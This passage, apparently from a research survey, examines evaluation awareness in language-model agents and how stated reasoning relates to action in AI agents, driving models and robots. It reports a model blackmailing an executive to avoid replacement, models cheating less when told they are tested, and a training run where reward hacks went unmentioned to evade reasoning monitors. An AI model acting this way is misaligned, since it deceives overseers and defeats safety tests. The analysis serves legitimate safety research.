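The stated pictures described so far concern a street, a table or a grid, but a language-model agent can also describe its situation as a whole, for instance by saying that the emails it is reading look invented and that someone is probably testing it. Researchers call recognising a test *evaluation awareness*. The reliability of safety tests depends on whether this awareness changes what the agent does, because an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test will behave worse in real use than its results suggest.

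The leading models now recognize many of their tests. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activations, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the readouts connect the recognition to a specific choice the model made. This is a judge's interpretation, not a measured effect on behavior, because nobody altered the model's recognition that it was being tested. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect.

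OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model writes about how it will be graded, and cautions that the alignment results should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43% because the two organisations used different scenarios and scoring rules.

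### Sorting runs by what the agent wrote

The easiest evidence to collect comes from sorting an agent's runs by whether it says it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an email agent at a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and found evidence of his affair. The researchers added a notice to the prompt telling the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real deployment, and that it should first think about which.

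| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of 500 runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | not given |

The percentages correspond to about 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324, a gap far too large to be chance. All 500 runs used the same prompt, so differences between scenarios can't explain it. But the model deliberated before giving its verdict, and the deliberation varied from run to run.

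Suppose that the verdict has no effect at all. In 65% of runs, the reasoning opens cautiously, by listing who might be harmed. Those runs call the scenario a test 95% of the time and end in blackmail 3% of the time. The other 35% call it a test 10% of the time and end in blackmail 60% of the time. Sorting by verdict would then give these blackmail rates:

```
called real   (0.65 × 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.60) / 0.3475 = 0.55
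called test   (0.65 × 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.60) / 0.6525 = 0.06
```

These are almost exactly the rates that Anthropic found, although in this example the cautious opening causes both the verdict and the restraint.

A model could also favour an action first and then judge its situation in a way that suits that action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 tracks a form of this as "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whichever conclusion is convenient for the task, for example that part of its environment is only simulated. In the blackmail study, Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about the model's "true beliefs", because the model's stated reasoning might not reflect what produced the action.

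The notice provides better causal evidence than the sorting. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced replacement, and in 96% when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate was at most 30%, even if every run without a verdict ended in blackmail. If the scenarios were otherwise the same, the notice caused most of that drop.

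The verdicts don't fully explain the drop, though. If they did, the rate should have returned to at least 86% in runs where the model said the scenario was real, but it reached only 55.1%. The model may still have had some doubt after its verdict, or the instruction to deliberate may have made it more careful whatever it concluded.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can also produce a stated picture that would not otherwise exist. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys open-weight models on scenarios of this kind and finds that most almost never mention a test. Removing instructions that told the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated test awareness even in capable models. What Claude Opus 4 wrote when asked is therefore uncertain evidence about its ordinary runs.

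### Telling the model that it is in a test

Experimenters can also set the belief from outside by adding a sentence that asserts it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that offers a tempting shortcut, with and without the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but it cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

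peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from one environment and one line, which peralice chose as the most telling from earlier tests. The line tells the model both that the setting is a benchmark and that someone is measuring its behavior. A control could separate these two claims by telling the model instead that supervisors review agents' behavior in a live system. If cheating fell just as far, being observed would explain the drop, rather than believing it was in a test.

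*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, compares this kind of intervention with sorting runs by whether they mention evaluation. When the researchers added a note telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, almost all of the models mentioned evaluation more often, and their bias fell greatly. Among runs without the note, those that mentioned evaluation were only somewhat less biased than the rest. The note may therefore have reduced bias mostly in ways that did not depend on the model mentioning evaluation, for instance by making it more careful whether or not it wrote why.

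*Value Leakage* also treats the drop as evidence that silent recognition of a test was not driving the bias, reasoning that a model that already knew it was being tested would not react to the note. This holds only if a model either knows it is being tested or has no suspicion at all. A model that weakly suspected a test could still react when the note confirmed it.

### Editing the statement in the reasoning

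Adding a line to the prompt shows only the line's total effect on behaviour, not how much of it comes through the model's own statement that it is being tested. Experiments that edit that statement have produced conflicting results about how much it contributes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises three of them. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning about being evaluated reduced how often models took covert actions, so part of the improvement they measured after training models against scheming might come from recognising tests. Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that such statements raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements into the reasoning of open-weight models and also compared the models' own runs, found only limited effects.

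Differences between models and tasks may explain much of this. Inserted text can also have less influence than text a model writes itself, as Macar and colleagues found in their blackmail experiments.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests another explanation, that different kinds of statements about tests have opposite effects. On FORTRESS prompts, the model Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Inserting the statements also raised or lowered compliance, depending on the kind of test they described. If one kind raised compliance by 15 points and the other lowered it by 15, an experiment that mixed them equally would find no effect.

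However, "The user is testing my boundaries" is a poor test of the belief because it also implies that the request crosses a boundary, and the model might refuse for that reason alone. A tester could also insert "this request crosses a boundary", which doesn't mention a test, and count only how much more the original sentence changes the model's behavior. The commands in driving texts cause the same problem.

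If the statements do make models refuse more often, they distort comparisons between successive models. According to Bharadwaj's summary, Aranguri and Bloom found that newer open-weight models mention evaluation more often and that this inflates their measured safety. A new version could then score better than the old one without being safer in use.

### Weakening the internal representation of a test

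If a model recognises a test but never writes that down, researchers can't change the recognition by editing the model's text, but they can by editing its activations. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, after finding that the model recognised many of its tests. According to the system card, as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, describes the experiment. The researchers looked for internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training and weakened some of them. Weakening a feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more.

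The most natural explanation is that recognising a test had been restraining the model, though the feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice that a request is dishonest. If so, weakening the feature could increase misbehavior in real use as well. Because the edit changed both the statements and the behavior, it shows that the feature influences both, but it doesn't show that the statements influence the behavior. Weakening the feature and then putting the statements back into the reasoning would show whether the statements affect behavior by themselves.

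*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar experiment on that model. Weakening directions associated with tests and monitoring made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The notes also report that more evaluation awareness was correlated with more misaligned behavior across six steering conditions. This is the opposite of the pattern in Sonnet 4.5, though six conditions are few and a strong edit can disturb a model in several ways at once.

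The direction of the effect varies in other models too. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, an early study of open-weight models, steered them towards and away from test awareness. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) note in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the effects on safety-related behavior differed between models in both size and sign. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* gives a reason to expect such differences. A model that recognises a test may try to pass it, or it may comply with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

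Hua and colleagues chose a behavior with no moral content, which avoided confusing recognition of a test with recognition of wrongdoing. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua's team trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model's activations towards ordinary use reduced the type hints. Because the researchers had trained the model to link this behavior to evaluations, the result can't show that other models have such a link. It is still a positive control, because it confirms that steering can suppress a behavior that depends on recognising a test.

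In June 2026, Anthropic's overall judgement was that evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects", even though the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones and its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. If peralice's result for Fable 5.2 holds up, that judgement does not apply to the newer model, and the effect has to be measured again for each release.

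### Recognition that never reaches the text

A test based only on what an agent writes will miss cases where the agent recognizes an evaluation but doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues report a striking example from the UK AI Security Institute, which counted how often two Claude models mentioned being evaluated unprompted and how often they identified an evaluation when asked afterwards.

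| Model | Mentioned it unprompted | Identified it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

The newer model seems much less aware of tests, judging only by its text. Its answers when asked afterwards suggest otherwise, although the question itself may have led it to judge that it was being tested.

Internal readouts let researchers look for signs that a model suspects a test without asking it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a trained system that converts an activation into a description in words. In one scenario, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It handled the conversations well, and neither side mentioned grading, but the decoded descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning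 whether the conversation was a role-play or a test.

Anthropic also found cases of silent recognition in which the model behaved badly. The readouts indicated that the model thought its environment was fake and offered an opportunity for an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway. The researchers mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model, so these cases show that both patterns occur but not how often.

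jeibros, in *Claude knows when you're testing it*, a blog post about research with these readouts, gives some rates. Unstated awareness appeared in fewer than 1% of transcripts from real users and in 16% to 26% of those from safety evaluations, and it fell when researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. The contrast suggests that the readouts track something real about tests. What they track is less certain. A description such as "synthetic conversation" may record only that the text has an artificial style.

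Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a model can behave differently when a context looks like a test, even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. Like Hua and colleagues, they used models trained to write more type hints in contexts that look like evaluations. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until a detector found no mention of evaluation. One model still used type hints 7.0% more in evaluation-like contexts than in matched deployment-like ones, and a smaller model used them 65.3% more.

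This result limits what the text edits can show. If removing every statement leaves an agent's behavior unchanged, the statements had little influence in those runs, but the agent's recognition that it was being tested may still have affected its behavior strongly. So the small effects Knecht and colleagues found are compatible with a strong effect of evaluation awareness itself.

Developers have sometimes had to discard results because a model said it was being tested. Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had often mentioned being tested in all three core scenarios. Anthropic wrote that it also expected high unstated awareness of testing "across the board" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

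### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Researchers can check a readout of silent recognition only if they know, for each prompt, whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get this information by training a model to reveal it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited examples, which discouraged it from discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

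The next table compares the original model's statements with the trained model's signs. In the last column, the prompt tells the trained model that it belongs to the invented family and is in an evaluation.

| Prompts | Original model mentions an evaluation's purpose | Original model mentions a test question | § without a system prompt | § when told of an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.0% | 34.5% | 90.8% | 99.9% |
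| HarmBench, harmful requests | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, chats with real users | 9.5% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 62.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment scenarios | 13.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The researchers then tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what § meant, and applied them before § appeared. None reliably predicted whether the trained model would write §.

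Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't yet reliably detect unstated awareness, even in what they consider an easy setting. The table gives a reason for caution about that conclusion. Without a system prompt, the sign mostly depends on whether the prompt is formatted like an exam question, and it is absent for harmful requests that the original model sometimes recognised as tests. A probe that correctly detected suspicion of a safety test would therefore score badly if the sign were used as the label. The extra training may also have changed the model's activations enough to mislead tools built on the original model.

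The § label fails most clearly on the agentic scenarios, where it appeared in only 0.4% of runs even when the prompt stated that the situation was an evaluation. Either the model didn't accept the statement, or it didn't apply its trained habit to long tasks with tools. These are the settings where developers most want to know whether an agent has recognised a test, but a missing § there is not evidence that the agent failed to recognise one.

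The methods tested did not include Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, so the result is not evidence for or against the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2. To test how well the autoencoder's descriptions detect silent recognition, researchers could train a model to leave a sign that also works in agentic scenarios, then score the descriptions against that sign.

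## Training and run-time checks that push statement and action together

A developer who finds that a car's text and path disagree can train the model differently or check the car's plans before it acts. Both approaches can increase agreement, but neither necessarily gives the text more influence over the action. Training the model to pass one of the tests also makes that influence harder to measure.

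### Better paths without better reasoning

Reinforcement learning often rewards a driving model for planning a path close to the one a human drove. Foutter and colleagues examined whether a model's reasoning improves along with its path. They used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator saw the camera image and both versions' reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. They also recorded which version's path was closer to the human's, separately for sideways and forward position.

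The sideways position improved most reliably when the annotator judged the newer text better, but it also improved when neither text fitted the scene and when the older text was better. The forward position improved about as much whether or not the texts fitted the scene, as long as the two texts were similar. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and path "inconclusive".

The comparison can't show that the text has no effect. Suppose both versions write "slow down for the car ahead" and act on it, but the newer one brakes more smoothly. Its path improves while its text stays the same, even though the text determined the manoeuvre. The study does show that developers can't infer better reasoning from better driving.

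### A critic used as a reward

Foutter and colleagues then trained a planner to produce consistent text by rewarding it for passing the consistency check described earlier. The check covers five pairs of items, from the scene and its description to the justification and the path. Pinocchio, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, estimates the probability that each pair is consistent.

Pinocchio learned from labels that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced from the camera view, an overhead drawing of the path and the car's speed. Some of the labelled examples came from human drives or from the planner, and others contained deliberate contradictions. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

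Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward was:

```
reward = −(path error in metres) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅
```

Each c is Pinocchio's probability that one pair is consistent. If all five are 0.9, their logarithms add up to −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, the sum is −2.72. Because the terms are weighted equally here, one clear contradiction penalizes the planner as much as 2.2 metres of path error.

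The researchers trained the same starting model with several other rewards for comparison. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country not included in the training data.

| Reward in training | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Scene fits description | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
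| Effect of swapping in other texts | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are the percentage-point differences between Pinocchio's 61.4% and the figures for expert reasoning and path accuracy. Pinocchio matched text to path best, but rewarding similarity to expert reasoning produced descriptions that fitted the scene better.

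Training on path accuracy alone raised consistency between text and path by almost 16 points, even though the reward did not depend on the text. This is probably because better driving produced fewer erratic paths that no sensible explanation could fit.

### How much is independent of the critic?

Gemini scored the consistency results, and its labels had also trained the critic, Pinocchio. Using Gemini as the final judge can catch errors that only Pinocchio makes, but not errors that both models make. The path error is the only one of these results that doesn't depend on Gemini, and it was about 4% worse with Pinocchio than with path accuracy as the only reward.

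The human check doesn't fully solve this problem, because the annotators judged examples collected before the planner trained against Pinocchio. Training favours whatever the critic scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake, so the critic may be less accurate on the trained planner's output than on the original sample. To measure how much of the gain is real, people could label a few hundred outputs from each planner without knowing which planner wrote them.

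The researchers also tested the planners on rare dangers. They used Gemini to edit hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 German scenes, and then to judge whether the text and the path were each appropriate to the hazard.

| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Both respond, for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
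| Trained on path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on similarity to expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5 is a difference between 7.6% (five of 66 scenes) and 4.6% (three of 65), which could easily be chance. The gap in the path column is larger, at 21 scenes against 10, but Alpamayo is a different model with different training. The fairer comparison is with the planner trained only on path accuracy, which responded in 16 scenes.

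The same figures suggest that the Pinocchio-trained planner often chooses its path without using its text. Its path responded in 21 scenes, but its text gave the right reason in only five of them. If text and path had responded independently at these rates, both would have responded in about four scenes. The criterion for the last column is stricter than both responding, so both may have responded in more than five scenes.

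A text edit would show whether training with Pinocchio made the path depend more on the text. The planners trained with and without Pinocchio started from the same model, so a tester could insert the same false sentences into both planners' text and compare how far their paths move. The same test would suit the planner in the third row of the earlier table, whose reward was meant to make its reasoning affect its path.

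### Two ways to earn the same reward

Rewarding agreement between text and path can change either one. Suppose that in one scene a model writes "yield" 60% of the time and "proceed" 40% of the time, but its path always yields, so the two agree in 60% of runs. Training can raise this to 100% by making the path follow whichever word the model has written, or by making the model always write "yield". Both solutions earn the same reward, but only the first makes the text influence the path.

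The second solution no longer works if the text keeps varying in ways the images don't predict, because the path can then match the text only if it depends on the text. A developer could create this variation by inserting a range of texts during training and rewarding paths that follow them, but this would also train the car to follow text that doesn't match the street.

The best evidence that an agreement reward can increase the text's influence comes from NVIDIA's models. Alpamayo-1.5, whose training included such a reward, responds more strongly to edited text than R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, but the two models also differ in other ways. Training two copies of one model, one with the reward and one without, would show whether the reward has this effect.

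### Choosing the action that fits the plan

A developer can also enforce agreement without retraining the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, do this for a robot arm that alternates between writing a plan and moving. Most of the arm's failures happened when it had a correct plan but didn't carry it out. In one example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. Their method adds three steps after each new plan:

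1. Generate several candidate action sequences from the same plan and camera images.
2. Predict what each sequence would lead to. In simulation, the researchers ran the candidates in parallel copies of the environment.
3. Have a vision-language model compare the predicted outcomes with the plan, then carry out the sequence that fits best.

This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. The method outperformed comparable ones by up to 15% when the arm had to combine skills in new ways, and Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 20% with unfamiliar instructions, objects or backgrounds. The gains over other methods grew with the amount of training data, because a better policy produces better candidates.

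Wu and colleagues describe this as enforcing faithfulness, meaning that the outcome matches the plan. The method doesn't change how the policy produces its actions. Suppose a robot arm ignores its text and reaches for one of three objects at random, so that it matches its plan a third of the time. With ten candidates and a perfect judge, at least one candidate would match in 98% of cases (1 − (2/3)¹⁰). The robot would then nearly always do what it had written, even though the text influenced none of the candidates.

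The text has some influence on the robot as a whole because the judge reads it. If a tester changed "soup" to "butter" in the judge's copy, the robot would pick up the butter, as long as one of the candidates did so. But the text can only affect the choice among actions the policy already proposes, much as the concept layer in Kenny and colleagues' car could only choose among candidate paths.

An agreement rate measured after this selection therefore provides almost no evidence about the policy. A tester should record how many candidates matched the plan before the judge chose one. Nine matches out of ten indicate that the policy reliably does what its plan describes, though not necessarily because of the plan. If only one in ten matches, the agreement comes from the judge's selection.

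The higher success rates don't show that the policy's own text matters either. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks actions at run time, but against language instructions rather than the policy's own text, and reports improvements of up to 45% in experiments with real robots. Some of the benefit of such checks may come from having several attempts to choose from.

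### Writing measurements into the reasoning

In *GRAVA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to tie a driving model's text more closely to both the scene and the action. The model writes out a graph of the objects that matter, with each object's position in the image, distance and motion. It then states how each object limits the car, makes a decision and continues directly with an action, such as "stop" or "cruise" with a few numbers. A fixed formula turns this action into a path, so no separate trained planner can override it.

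However, the model still has the images when it chooses the action, so it can act on them directly and bypass its stated reasoning. The reinforcement learning stage scores only the resulting drive and gives the reasoning and the action the same credit, so the model can get the full reward even if its action doesn't depend on its reasoning. The example graphs were also made partly by working backwards from a human's path to the objects that could explain it.

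On a private set of difficult scenes, the full method improved the overall driving score by 20.5% over predicting actions alone, which shows that the reasoning is useful, at least in training. Liu and colleagues also replaced reasoning that had led to poor driving with better reasoning. This changed the action and substantially improved the path, so the text can influence the action. But the reasoning ends in a driving decision, so the model may have followed the new decision rather than the new description. Like the test that gave a robot policy better plans from a solver, this edit also doesn't show whether the model would follow *false* reasoning.

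GRAVA's format would allow a much sharper test. One of its examples describes a vehicle stopped 15 metres ahead. A car approaching it at 10 m/s has to brake at about 3.3 m/s² to stop in time. If a tester changed only the stated distance, to 40 metres, and kept the decision to slow down, a planner that used that distance would need to brake at only 1.25 m/s². The change in braking would come from the description alone, and the tester could predict its size.

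### When training hides what a test looks for

Rewarding a test result can make the test less informative, as an accident at Google showed. In a small training run that did not feed into any released model, a penalty meant to stop a model from reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, was also applied to its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

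During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in language therefore greatly overstates the fall in openly mentioned hacks. It may mostly reflect shorter or vaguer mentions. A monitor that searched for particular words would have missed more hacks than one that assessed meaning.

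In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the text caused the change. But this was only one small run, and models may differ in how easily they adapt what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling their written reasoning.

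Pinocchio's reward doesn't penalise a planner for disclosing anything, so it shouldn't encourage silence in the same way, but it could encourage vagueness. "Adjust speed for traffic" is consistent with almost any path, while "brake for the cyclist on the left" rules out many. Foutter and colleagues limit this by making the planner choose its final command from a fixed list, but the description and the justification are free text. Counting the specific objects and distances in the text before and after training would reveal a drift towards vagueness.

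Basing the reward on text edits would not remove the problem either. In training, edited texts often conflict with the images and the model's own texts usually don't, so a network could learn to follow the text only when it detects a conflict. It would then pass the edit test and still ignore its own reasoning in ordinary driving. Kang and colleagues' work on altered sums suggests that language models can detect such conflicts. A developer should keep at least one kind of test out of training, such as swapping in texts that the model itself wrote for the same scene.

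### Errors that reach the wheels

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if training makes the text drive the path, a mistake in the text can become a mistake in the driving. Tightly coupled models such as Alpamayo-1.5 carry this risk, but their text is informative about what the car will do. ORION's looser coupling protects the driving from mistakes in the text, but as a result the text doesn't explain the driving.

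In the researchers' tests, when a pedestrian stood in the lane more than ten metres ahead, ORION's text described something that wasn't there in 60% to 72% of cases. Its answers contradicted one another in 14% of the outputs they checked by hand. When ORION was within ten metres of a red light and mentioned the light, it gave the right colour only 54% of the time. A car that followed this text would be extremely dangerous, so ORION drives as well as it does partly because its path doesn't depend on what its text means.

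Alpamayo-1.5 makes fewer mistakes, but each one does more harm. Near the red light, its text mentioned the light 88.5% of the time and gave the right colour in 87.3% of those cases, so it named the wrong colour roughly 11% of the time. The simulator's unfamiliar images probably inflate both this error rate and the text's influence on the model's actions. Both the error rate and the harm per error should be lower on real roads, though nobody has published measurements of either.

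How much the text should influence the car's actions depends on whether the text is more accurate than the route that bypasses it. Increasing the text's influence before improving its accuracy could make the car easier to understand but more likely to crash.

### Limiting both harms

Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the planner, or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions. They don't build either design, but we can work out what each would involve.

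One way to limit the text's influence is to let it make the car more cautious but never less cautious. The car would plan one path from the images alone and another from the images and the text, then follow the slower one. Suppose each planner misses 5% of pedestrians and brakes at 5% of empty crosswalks.

| | Either planner alone | Slower of the two, errors independent | Slower of the two, errors always coincide |
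|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missed | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Braking at an empty crosswalk | 5% | 9.75% | 5% |

The real figures would fall in between, because both planners use the same cameras and would often fail together, for example in fog. This design could help in cases like the one where inserting "road is clear" made Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian, but only if the planner stopped for that pedestrian without any text, which the experiment did not test. It would not help with the phantom obstacles that left the same model stuck on the suburban route.

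Someone reading the log could infer from "pedestrian ahead" that the car was going to slow, but could not infer from "clear" that it was going to drive on.

Catching phantom obstacles requires checking the text itself. GRAVA's format makes this easier because it gives each object's location in the image, which a separate detector can examine. But the detector will sometimes miss a real pedestrian that the model has described correctly, and deleting that sentence could cause a crash. A safer rule would only soften the response when the detector doesn't confirm an object, for instance by slowing down instead of stopping abruptly.

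A car that already computes two paths could also record the distance between them. A crash investigator could use that distance to estimate how much the text affected the car's path at that moment. The comparison should use a path computed from neutral or contrary text as well as one computed from no text, because changing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affected its output, but deleting it had little effect.
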